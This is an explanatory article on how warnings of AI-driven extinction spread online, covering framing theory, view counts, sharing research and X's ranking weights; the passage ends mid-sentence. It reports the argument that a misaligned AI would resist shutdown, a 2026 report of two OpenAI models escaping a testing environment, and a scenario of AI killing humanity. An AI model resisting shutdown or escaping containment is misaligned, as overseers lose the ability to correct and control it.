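# How Warnings of AI Extinction Spread on Social Media, and How News About AI Leaders Is Framed

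## What an AI extinction warning is, and how framing and reach are measured

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians have all issued them, and since 2023 they have spread from specialist forums to open letters, news reports and social media feeds. An insider warning is one from a current or former employee of an AI company. The most widely seen example is the resignation post that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published on the social platform X on 8 September 2026. News about the people who run AI companies, especially Sam Altman of OpenAI, spreads through the same feeds, mostly as clips, screenshots and headlines.

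How far a message spreads, whether it changes minds and whether it is true are separate questions. People often treat evidence about one as if it settled another, so the terms need to be used carefully.

### The claim and the numbers attached to it

Most of the warnings rest on the argument that people might permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Several companies are trying to build it, but nobody has a reliable way to give such a system goals that people could live with, or to correct the goals afterwards. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist shutdown, since it couldn't achieve the goal while switched off, and it might succeed if it could out-plan its makers. Coxon's version, which Huamani (2026) quoted for the Associated Press in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, emphasizes the power of such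 systems, which could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Critics tend to dispute the claims about the system's goals and its resistance to shutdown. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves. Huamani noted that other skeptics see AI companies' talk of doom as a way to make their products seem all-powerful.

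Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because it also covers the risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive under machines they can never overrule. Signing a statement about AI risk therefore does not necessarily mean that someone fears extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reprinted its preamble, which lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to possible extinction. Someone could sign because they worry about economic obsolescence and still think extinction far-fetched.

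Definitions of superintelligence also vary. That preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* such tasks. A system could meet the second definition years before the first, so two experts who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may simply be using different definitions.

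Many warnings include a p(doom), the speaker's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and members of the online rationalist community, and became widely known in 2023. A p(doom) is a personal judgement, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, the way insurers calculate one for house fires.

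Two such estimates are comparable only if they cover the same outcome and the same period, and often they share neither. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has given 10% to 20%, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that figure as the odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe", with no date. Hinton's range is therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate, which is for a more specific disaster and has a deadline. Ten years without extinction also wouldn't refute a 10% estimate, because a 10% chance of extinction means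 a 90% chance of survival.

### Frames

A frame is a choice of what to make prominent in a story. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the standard account, gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which picked out civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and its omissions can matter as much as its content.

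Extinction warnings differ in this respect. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), defines a problem (extinction) and offers a vague remedy (make it a global priority). It blames nobody, which may help explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it. Coxon's post blames two named companies, which he accused of "gambling with our lives". The *Fortune* reporter Forlini (2026) found the post weak on remedy, complaining that it did not tell people what they were supposed to do.

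Framing can strongly affect how readers see an event, even when every word of the story is true. Suppose a safety researcher resigns from Larkfield, an invented AI company, six weeks before it first sells shares to the public. The researcher's farewell letter says that AI could slip out of human control, and that Larkfield's chief executive ignored the safety team's objections for a year. Three editors read the letter, and each writes a different headline.

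| Headline | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher quits Larkfield, warning that AI could slip out of human control | Humanity may lose control of AI | The technology itself | Hardly any | None |
| Larkfield chief ignored safety team for a year, says departing researcher | A powerful company has a careless leader | The chief executive | Blame for one person | Implied: replace or restrain the chief |
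| Larkfield loses safety researcher six weeks before share sale | The share sale may suffer | A badly timed departure | None | Implied: investors should take care |

All three headlines are accurate, but only the first would relay an extinction warning. Its readers might worry about humanity, while readers of the second might worry about one executive and readers of the third about money.

These are emphasis frames, which draw attention to different aspects of the same issue. An equivalence frame puts the same information in logically equivalent words (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). In the classic demonstration, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average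 result. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22% did. An AI example would be "a 10% chance that everyone dies" and "a 90% chance that humanity comes through". Brugman adds that equivalence frames can also work through the choice of scale. For example, a 10% risk over ten years is the same as a risk of about 1% a year, if spread evenly, but the second version sounds calmer.

Brugman cites a review of framing experiments in political communication in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Emphasis frames are closer to how politicians and journalists talk, but they make results harder to interpret. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object that a text about financial risks and a text about social consequences differ in content as well as presentation, and that a definition of framing broad enough to cover both would include most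 persuasion. The objection applies to AI. If people who read about extinction end up more worried than people who read about biased hiring software, the cause may be the news that experts fear extinction, more than the wording. Brugman also cites work showing that equivalence frames can convey information, because a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can tell the audience which side the speaker is on.

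Agenda-setting, by contrast, refers to the strong correlation between how much the media emphasize an issue and how important audiences think it is. Scheufele and Tewksbury explain that agenda-setting is about *whether* people think about an issue, while framing is about *how* they think about it. The three Larkfield headlines frame the event in three ways, but for agenda-setting each is one more story about AI. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's account, framing works by persuading people that one idea applies to another. The 2023 extinction statement does this by placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which invites readers to think about treaties and inspections.

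Scheufele and Tewksbury also suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while a framing effect probably needs an audience that pays attention. This is a conjecture, and they describe the experimental support as mixed. If it is right, a post that millions of people scroll past could make AI seem a more important public issue to them without changing how they understand it.

Finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it. Entman stresses that readers bring their own mental categories, and may miss what the writer emphasised or focus on something in an obscure part of the text. Sociologists go further and treat frames as schemas of interpretation that whole groups share and fight over. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and interviewed 57 AI professionals.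 They found three main contests: how developers make AI, what kind of mind it has, and whether to slow or speed up its development. Extinction warnings are part of the third contest.

### What platforms count

Engagement means the recorded actions on a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, saves and watch time. A like takes one tap and usually signals approval. A repost shows the message to a new audience, though people also repost things to mock them. Watch time measures how long someone watched a video, and may include viewers who disagreed with it.

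A view is one display of a post, as the platform counts it, and is a much weaker event than a repost. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, his post drew roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg, or about one repost for every 200 views.

X and YouTube count views differently, so a million views on one is not equivalent to a million on the other. On X, any logged-in user who sees a post anywhere on the site adds to its total. X's *About view counts* states that repeat views by the same person may count, that viewing a post once on the web and once on a phone counts as two views, and that users add to the total when they look at their own posts. YouTube filters more. According to its *How engagement metrics are counted*, the company may discard "low-quality playbacks", such as one person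 playing a video on several devices, and may freeze a counter while it checks the views. YouTube also counts public and billable ad views differently. For an ad in its short-video feed, the public counter records a view as soon as the video starts, but a billable view requires a click or, if the ad is longer than ten seconds, ten seconds of watching.

In September 2026, several news reports confused views of a post with the number of people or accounts it reached. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) correctly gave the figure for Coxon's post as over 115 million views. The same day, Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". The next day's version kept the phrase. Lichtenberg first referred to views, but later in the same article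 wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X".

X's public counter gives only total views, so the number of people who saw the post is unknown. If the average viewer saw it twice, 100 million views came from 50 million people, and if the average was four times, they came from 25 million. Coxon also wrote more than one post, and adding up the views of several posts by one author will count many readers more than once.

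The size of X gives a rough check on the figure of 100 million people reached in one night. Social Media Today reported that X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, citing a stock market filing by SpaceX, X's parent company. The filing gives that number for X and its chatbot, Grok, combined, so 100 million people would be at least 18% of X's monthly users. Reaching that many in one night is not impossible, but a view count cannot establish that it happened.

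The count can also be too low, because X leaves out views of posts embedded in other websites and cannot count people who learned of the warning from television, a screenshot on another platform or a friend. The number of people who came across Coxon's message in some form could therefore be smaller or larger than the view count.

### Concern, salience and willingness to act

Even an exact count of the people a message reached would not measure its effect on them. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things they care about or vote on. (Entman instead uses "salience" to mean the prominence of a piece of information in a text.) Concern can be high when salience is low. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI wiping out humanity, but name rent as the country's biggest problem and vote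 on rent.

Willingness to act is a further step, and some acts take more effort than others. Signing an online statement takes a minute, while phoning a legislator, giving money or changing one's vote takes more. Agreeing with a proposal in a poll takes no effort. Hardin reported a Future of Life Institute finding that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That figure measured support among people who had just heard the question, some of whom may never have thought about it before. Forlini described a public left "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next" by one doomsday post after another. This is a reporter's impression, not a measurement, but concern could rise without leading to action.

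### A short timeline

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It collected more than 31,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The superintelligence statement followed on 22 October 2025 and soon had over 50,000 signatures. O'Brien (2025) reported that its signatories ranged from prominent computer scientists to Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. In February 2026 Sharma left Anthropic, and in April *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Sam Altman. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately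 pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon resigned on 8 September.

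## How warnings are written to be shared

Since 2023, people who fear AI-driven extinction have published warnings ranging from a single sentence to a book. A warning's form affects who will sign it, how easily strangers can repeat it, and which objections it attracts.

### Statements, scenarios, books and resignations

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 contains no argument and gets its force from its signatures. Its brevity helped to collect them, because each added sentence would have given someone a reason not to sign. A list of famous signatories is news when it appears but leaves little to report afterwards. Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits such big names with bringing AI risk to the forefront, but adds that existential risk mostly dropped out of the major media over the next couple of years.

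The signatures can also count against a statement. A commentary on The State of AI, a business site, describes the 2023 statement as very shrewd marketing by the company heads who signed it. The opinion-research firm Engagious reports in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also lost the statement some support. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, some people who rejected the comparison might still favour action to reduce the risk.

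The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban, which people trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign. Its organisers instead gathered signatures from across the political spectrum. The list includes both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, which suggests to readers of almost any politics that someone on their side is worried.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity. Readers who would give up on an argument about goals and training can follow a plot. But detail makes a story feel more likely even though each added detail lowers its probability. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the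 whole chain has a chance of about 11%. (This is not an estimate of the overall risk, since a catastrophe could happen in some other way.) Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered 2027 as a plausible year, but the title doesn't convey their uncertainty. If the year passes without the events they describe, many people will probably treat the whole argument as refuted.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states their thesis, so anyone who photographs the book or complains about it repeats the claim. The title also implies the remedy, that nobody should build it. The book limits the prediction to superintelligence made with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, according to a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. The title drops that condition, so people who see only the title may think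 Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no superintelligence could ever be safe. The two often make their points through fairy tales, parables and science fiction, which are easy to retell. Ethics Unwrapped found the stories entertaining and plausible on their face, but had difficulty assessing the arguments and declined to judge most of them.

A resignation differs from all of these because the speaker visibly gives something up. A chief executive who signs a statement keeps the job and the shares. An employee who resigns loses a salary and sometimes risks more. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said that it would not take the equity back.)

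Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Someone who leaves with valuable shares and several job offers has not sacrificed much. A resignation also does not guarantee an audience. After about a day, Coxon's post had over a hundred times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's had after two days.

### Which words people click on and share

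The best experimental evidence on wording comes from headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story by showing them at random to visitors, so any consistent difference in clicks had to come from the wording. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, which covered 53,699 headlines and over 205 million displays. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline drew 139 clicks per 10,000 displays, so one more negative word would bring in about three more.

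Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, later reported that a technical fault may have spoiled random assignment in 22% of the tests. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results barely changed.

Their results for particular emotions are less encouraging for people writing about extinction. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would attract readers, but words associated with fear lowered clicks slightly and anger had no clear effect. Words associated with sadness raised clicks slightly, while moral words lowered them. The researchers suggest this may be because clicking is private and sharing is public. Fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to show to others.

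Older research on sharing fits that suggestion. In the autumn of 2008, about a fifth of the 6,956 articles on the *New York Times* home page reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed stories. An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average (roughly, clearly more than most articles) had a 34% higher chance of making the list. The increase was 30% for awe, 30% for practical usefulness and 21% for anxiety, while sadness reduced the chance by 16%.

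The proposed explanation for the emotional results is that anger, awe and anxiety increase arousal, which makes people more likely to share, whereas sadness makes them passive. In a small follow-up experiment, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. One group read "United Smashes Guitars", in which the airline refused to pay, and rated their willingness to share the story at 5.7 out of 7. The other group read "United Dents Guitars", in which the airline offered to help with the cost, and rated their willingness at 3.4.

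In the *New York Times* data, readers e-mailed positive articles more than negative ones, but the reverse seems to hold on social media. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), which covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites, reports that Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. Perhaps people e-mail an article because they think a friend will enjoy it, but post a link to express an opinion.

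A warning can also reach few people but prompt those who see it to share it. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of food scares on TikTok, found that the median fear video had 1,033 views, compared with 2,741 for other videos. Yet viewers shared the fear videos about 1.7 times as often per view, after adjustment for views, length, year and topic, and comments kept arriving for longer. This might be because frightening material puts many people off but makes the rest want to warn somebody. But a friend who is warned about contaminated food can throw it away, and people may not have the same reason to pass on a warning about superintelligence.

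Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is an accusation as well as a frightening image. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of language in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They counted moral-emotional words, which carry both a moral judgement and an emotion, in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

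The finding became famous, but a later study mostly failed to reproduce it. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six new sets of tweets and found the pattern in only two. When they adjusted those two for other influences, such as the author's follower count, the pattern remained in one. They also found that in five of the six sets, the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. In datasets this large, many irrelevant features correlate with retweets, so a correlation is poor evidence that the wording caused the sharing.

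Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages and found 15% more reposts per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At 12% per word, a post with three such words would get about 40% more reposts than a post with none. At the original estimate of 20%, it would get about 73% more.

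In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a word list to judge the moral content of tweets. They found an association with retweets in seven of the nine earlier data sets, and it was often much stronger than the word list had shown. The work is unfinished, and it addresses measurement error more than the objection about causes, because nobody randomly assigned the wording of these tweets, whereas Upworthy did randomly assign its headlines.

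The effect may depend on who gets the blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that moral-emotional wording spread widely on Chinese social media when people framed an issue around individuals, but the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. If the same holds for AI, a post that accuses a chief executive should spread further than one that blames competition between companies, even if competition is the better explanation.

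Evidence about AI content itself is thin. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compares keywords in YouTube videos about AI with the videos' views, likes and comments. Ethical controversies and the idea of conscious AI attracted many comments. Privacy, job displacement and misinformation appealed to a wider audience than technical or future-oriented material. These are again correlations, and some comments may be objections. Expert names may also do little for engagement. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), climate videos that appealed to authority had lower engagement, while moral appeals were associated with 2.1% more likes.

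None of these studies measured belief, and Robertson and colleagues caution that their click data do not show what readers felt. People may also notice a message without acting on it. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of over a million posts linking to Change.org petitions, in which outrage drew attention to the petitions but did not always lead people to sign them.

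### Matt Shumer's essay

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, posted an essay of nearly 5,000 words on X, titled "Something Big Is Happening". In it he warns that AI will soon take over much of the work people do on a screen. He does not mention extinction in the version that *Fortune* carried the next day, but his post is a good example of the long personal essay, a form that relies on intimacy.

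Shumer opens the *Fortune* version of *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) by recalling February 2020, when few people were worried about a virus overseas, and suggests that AI has reached the same stage. He addresses "the people in my life" who don't work in the industry and promises them the truth instead of the "polite, cocktail-party version". According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he first wrote the essay for his parents because he could find nothing that was both accurate and easy for people outside technology to read.

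Shumer admits he has almost no influence over where AI is going, and presents himself as a witness. He says he describes an app to the AI, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He relies on Amodei's authority for his forecast, citing Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Shumer calls Amodei probably the most safety-focused chief executive in the industry, and adds that many insiders think the prediction is too conservative. He doesn't name the insiders, or the law-firm partner in another of his examples. Amodei's company sells the technology, so his prediction could be well informed, self-interested or both.

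In the essay, Shumer tells readers who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and were unimpressed that they were right at the time, but that the free versions most people use are more than a year behind the paid ones. He advises them to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, spend an hour a day experimenting with it and build up some savings. Extinction warnings seldom give individuals anything so manageable to do. At the end, Shumer asks readers to share the essay with someone they care about, which presents reposting it as an act of kindness.

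The essay's view count passed 20 million within 24 hours, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* recorded 33 million views and 53,000 likes, or about one like for every 620 views. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him write it* reported over 60 million views by Wednesday evening. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the count at 73 million on Thursday morning, but cautioned that X's metrics are not always reliable. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. If these figures are roughly right, most of the views came in the first two days.

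Some critics called the essay an advertisement. Tim Rice of the *Daily Wire*, quoted by Mediaite, mocked a seller of AI tools for telling people that their only way out was to pay for AI tools. Shumer does benefit when AI looks indispensable, because his company, OthersideAI, makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, and he backs other AI companies. But the *Fortune* version would be an odd advertisement for HyperWrite, since it recommends Claude and ChatGPT instead, though it also invites readers to follow Shumer on X for advice about which model to use.

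Jeffrey Bilbro, editor of *Front Porch Republic*, dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad". Shumer acknowledged that AI had helped to write it, and said that this proved his point. Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* argued similarly that if machine-written text could persuade so many people that AI would be enormously disruptive, they should think disruption more likely. This is a reasonable argument about the jobs of people who write for a living, but it has much less bearing on the jobs of accountants or nurses.

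Other replies addressed the forecast. Matt Walsh, a host at Rice's outlet, called the essay "really good" and agreed that AI would wipe out millions of jobs. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer who reviews films for the *Washington Examiner*, replied that AI was not replacing senior engineers and accused Shumer of lying for engagement. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI could complete long tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

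Briefly quotes Shumer's defence that people deserve to know and prepare "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening". He may have chosen the number only for the sake of argument. But readers of the *Fortune* version would probably not guess that he was prepared to defend it on those odds, because he writes there that AI's trajectory "only goes one direction" and that the future "is already here".

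SFist's *AI insiders are sounding alarms* (2026) grouped Shumer's essay with a wave of grave public statements from AI insiders, and Sharma's resignation came in the same month. Sharma had quit a safety job at a leading laboratory. Shumer had never held such a job, yet after two days his essay had about 73 times as many views as Sharma's post. The subject may explain part of the gap, because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of the world. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk the least. But the two posts also differed in their advice, in how directly they addressed the reader and probably in how many followers their authors had, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the subject. Seven months later Coxon's thread, which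 did warn of extinction, overtook Shumer's essay.

A campaigner who sees such results might choose to talk about jobs while worrying mainly about extinction. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks this kind of choice. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. But choosing the most effective of several sincere worries is ordinary campaigning, so the objection is stronger against a group that spreads a worry it doesn't share.

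## How platforms turn engagement into reach

X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. A model ranks the posts, largely by predicting how each user will respond to them. Someone who follows nobody in the AI industry can therefore see a researcher's warning about extinction if the model predicts a strong enough reaction to it.

### How X builds a feed

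According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, the platform first gathers candidate posts to show a user. A component called Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix represents the user and each post as lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The user's numbers depend partly on what the user recently liked, shared and replied to, so someone who replies to posts about AI, even to disagree, will probably get more of them.

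Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, and old posts. The age cutoff is 48 hours according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the same code, the limit depends on where the system found the post. An age limit may help explain why Matt Shumer's essay got most of its views in two days, though interest in most posts fades quickly anyway.

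Phoenix next makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post, including the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, block its author or report it. X combines the predictions into a score, makes some adjustments and selects the 50 highest-scoring posts, of which about 35 reach the screen. It selects more than it shows because a final check removes posts that break the rules or look like spam.

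That check is stricter for strangers than for followers. If X's software flags a campaigner's post as possible spam, followers may keep seeing and liking it while it disappears from everyone else's recommendations. The campaigner would get the usual reactions from followers and might conclude that the wider public wasn't interested.

### The scoring formula

The score is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

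The weights express how much X values each action. In 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, according to the updated list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, reported another reading of the 2023 release, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts rather than 13.5. In both readings, a reply counted for far more than a like.

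In August 2026 X published new weights, which kept a like at 0.5 and a repost at 1 but set a reply at 5. Two invented posts illustrate the difference this makes. Post A says that AI will help to cure diseases, and people tend to like it and move on. Post B says that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and it gets half the likes but four times the replies, many of them from people who think it is nonsense. For a typical user, the predictions and scores might be as follows, leaving out all other actions.

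| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of a repost | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.035 | 0.055 |

Post B scores higher both times, although its lead shrinks from 137% to 57%. The formula has no term for whether a reply agrees with the post, so people who reply to a warning to ridicule it can help spread it.

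The 2026 list also rewards actions that carry a post to somebody else. Sending a post by private message has a weight of 5, and copying its link has a weight of 20, or 40 times that of a like. An appeal to send a warning to your family, like the one at the end of Shumer's essay, asks for the actions that X now values most. (X had not published its current weights when Shumer posted, so it isn't clear that they helped him.)

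Reports have a weight of −234. As Antipov explains, the weight applies to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, which is on average over a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so the weight has to be large for reports to affect the score much. If the model predicted a one in 10,000 chance that our typical user would report Post B, the post's score would fall from 0.055 to about 0.032, slightly below Post A's. Soon after the release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct them.

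X says it counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so opponents of a warning can't easily lower its ranking by agreeing in a group chat to report it. Their reports might still prompt a separate review by X's moderators.

X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would leave Post B at 0.041, still ahead of Post A if Post A came from a followed account. Reposts and replies by followed accounts get the same reduction. If one author has several posts competing for a place in the feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, which should make it harder for a single person's thread to fill a feed. X can also lift a post with under 1,000 views, from an author with under 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. This gives a junior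 employee with a few hundred followers a small chance of being noticed.

### What X released in 2026 and what it withheld

X first published part of its ranking code in 2023, when Elon Musk promised to keep it up to date. According to Social Media Today, X never did. X released a new version in January 2026 but left out the weights included in the earlier one "for security reasons". In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says such releases give only a pretense of transparency, since nobody could use them to audit the feed.

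The January version did reveal a change of method. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the earlier system used the likes, shares and replies a post had received, whereas the new one uses a model's predictions of what each user will do. The 2023 formula also used predictions, so the larger change was probably in how X makes them. X says it has eliminated every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant and now uses a model derived from the Grok chatbot instead. An engineer can therefore no longer simply look up why a post about AI did well, because the answer is mostly in the numbers the model learned in training.

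The release of 13 August 2026 addressed part of the criticism. It was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, the filters and the code that trains Phoenix. X also began testing a tool that shows some users whether their posts carry labels that limit who sees them. Until then, a campaigner who suspected X of suppressing warnings about AI had little way to check.

Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping spammers. According to an anonymous inventory, *What's missing* (2026), X also did not publish the numbers that the working version of Phoenix learned in training. If that is right, an outsider can check what X would do with a predicted 0.8% chance of a reply, but not whether Phoenix would predict 0.8% for a given warning. Readers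 of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also pointed out that nobody outside the company can confirm that the site runs the published code.

These gaps matter because a feed can favour some views even if no line of its code explicitly does so. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on past reactions will learn to promote whatever makes people angry. Such a model might also learn to promote whatever makes them afraid, but the published code isn't enough to show whether it does.

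Jacob Coxon resigned 26 days after the August release, so the published weights are the best available description of the feed that carried his warning, though X can change them at any time.

### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube has long tried to maximise the time people spend watching. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), describe the system YouTube used then. Like X's, it first gathered candidates and then ranked them, but by expected watch time per display. The engineers explain that ranking by clicks had promoted deceptive videos, which people opened and then abandoned.

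Ranking videos by watch time favours longer warnings. Suppose that one in ten people who are offered a 30-second clip about extinction watch it all, and that one in ten who are offered a two-hour interview watch 12 minutes. The clip averages 3 seconds of viewing each time it is offered, and the interview averages 72. YouTube has since added other signals, including surveys that ask viewers whether a video was worth their time, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, such a system would favour a worried scientist who can talk for two hours over a one-sentence statement.

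TikTok's formula looks more like X's. The *New York Times* article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) gives a simplified version from an internal document. The formula adds up the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, plus the expected playing time, each multiplied by a weight. The weights remained secret, and the formula may have changed since. TikTok has also said that its recommendations don't directly use an author's follower count, so an unknown person's video about AI can reach many people if strangers keep watching it. Because videos play automatically, the first few seconds matter a lot.

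X has been moving in the same direction. In 2023 its formula apparently ignored how long people paused over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, arguing that rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts a user will spend on a post. On paper, five predicted seconds are worth as much as a 4% chance of a like, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against treating such sums as exchange rates because the model may rescale its predictions. A long essay could benefit from this change if people stop to read it.

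### Spread as a branching process

Ranking determines how many people see a post at a given moment. Treating spread as a branching process, the model epidemiologists use for the early stages of an outbreak, helps explain how small differences can grow into enormous ones. Some people see a post, a few of them repost it, and some of the people who see those reposts repost it in turn.

Let R be the chance that a view leads to a repost, multiplied by the number of new views that each repost brings. R is then the average number of further views that one view produces. If a post starts with V views, the first round of reposts adds V × R, the second adds V × R², and so on. For R below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total comes to

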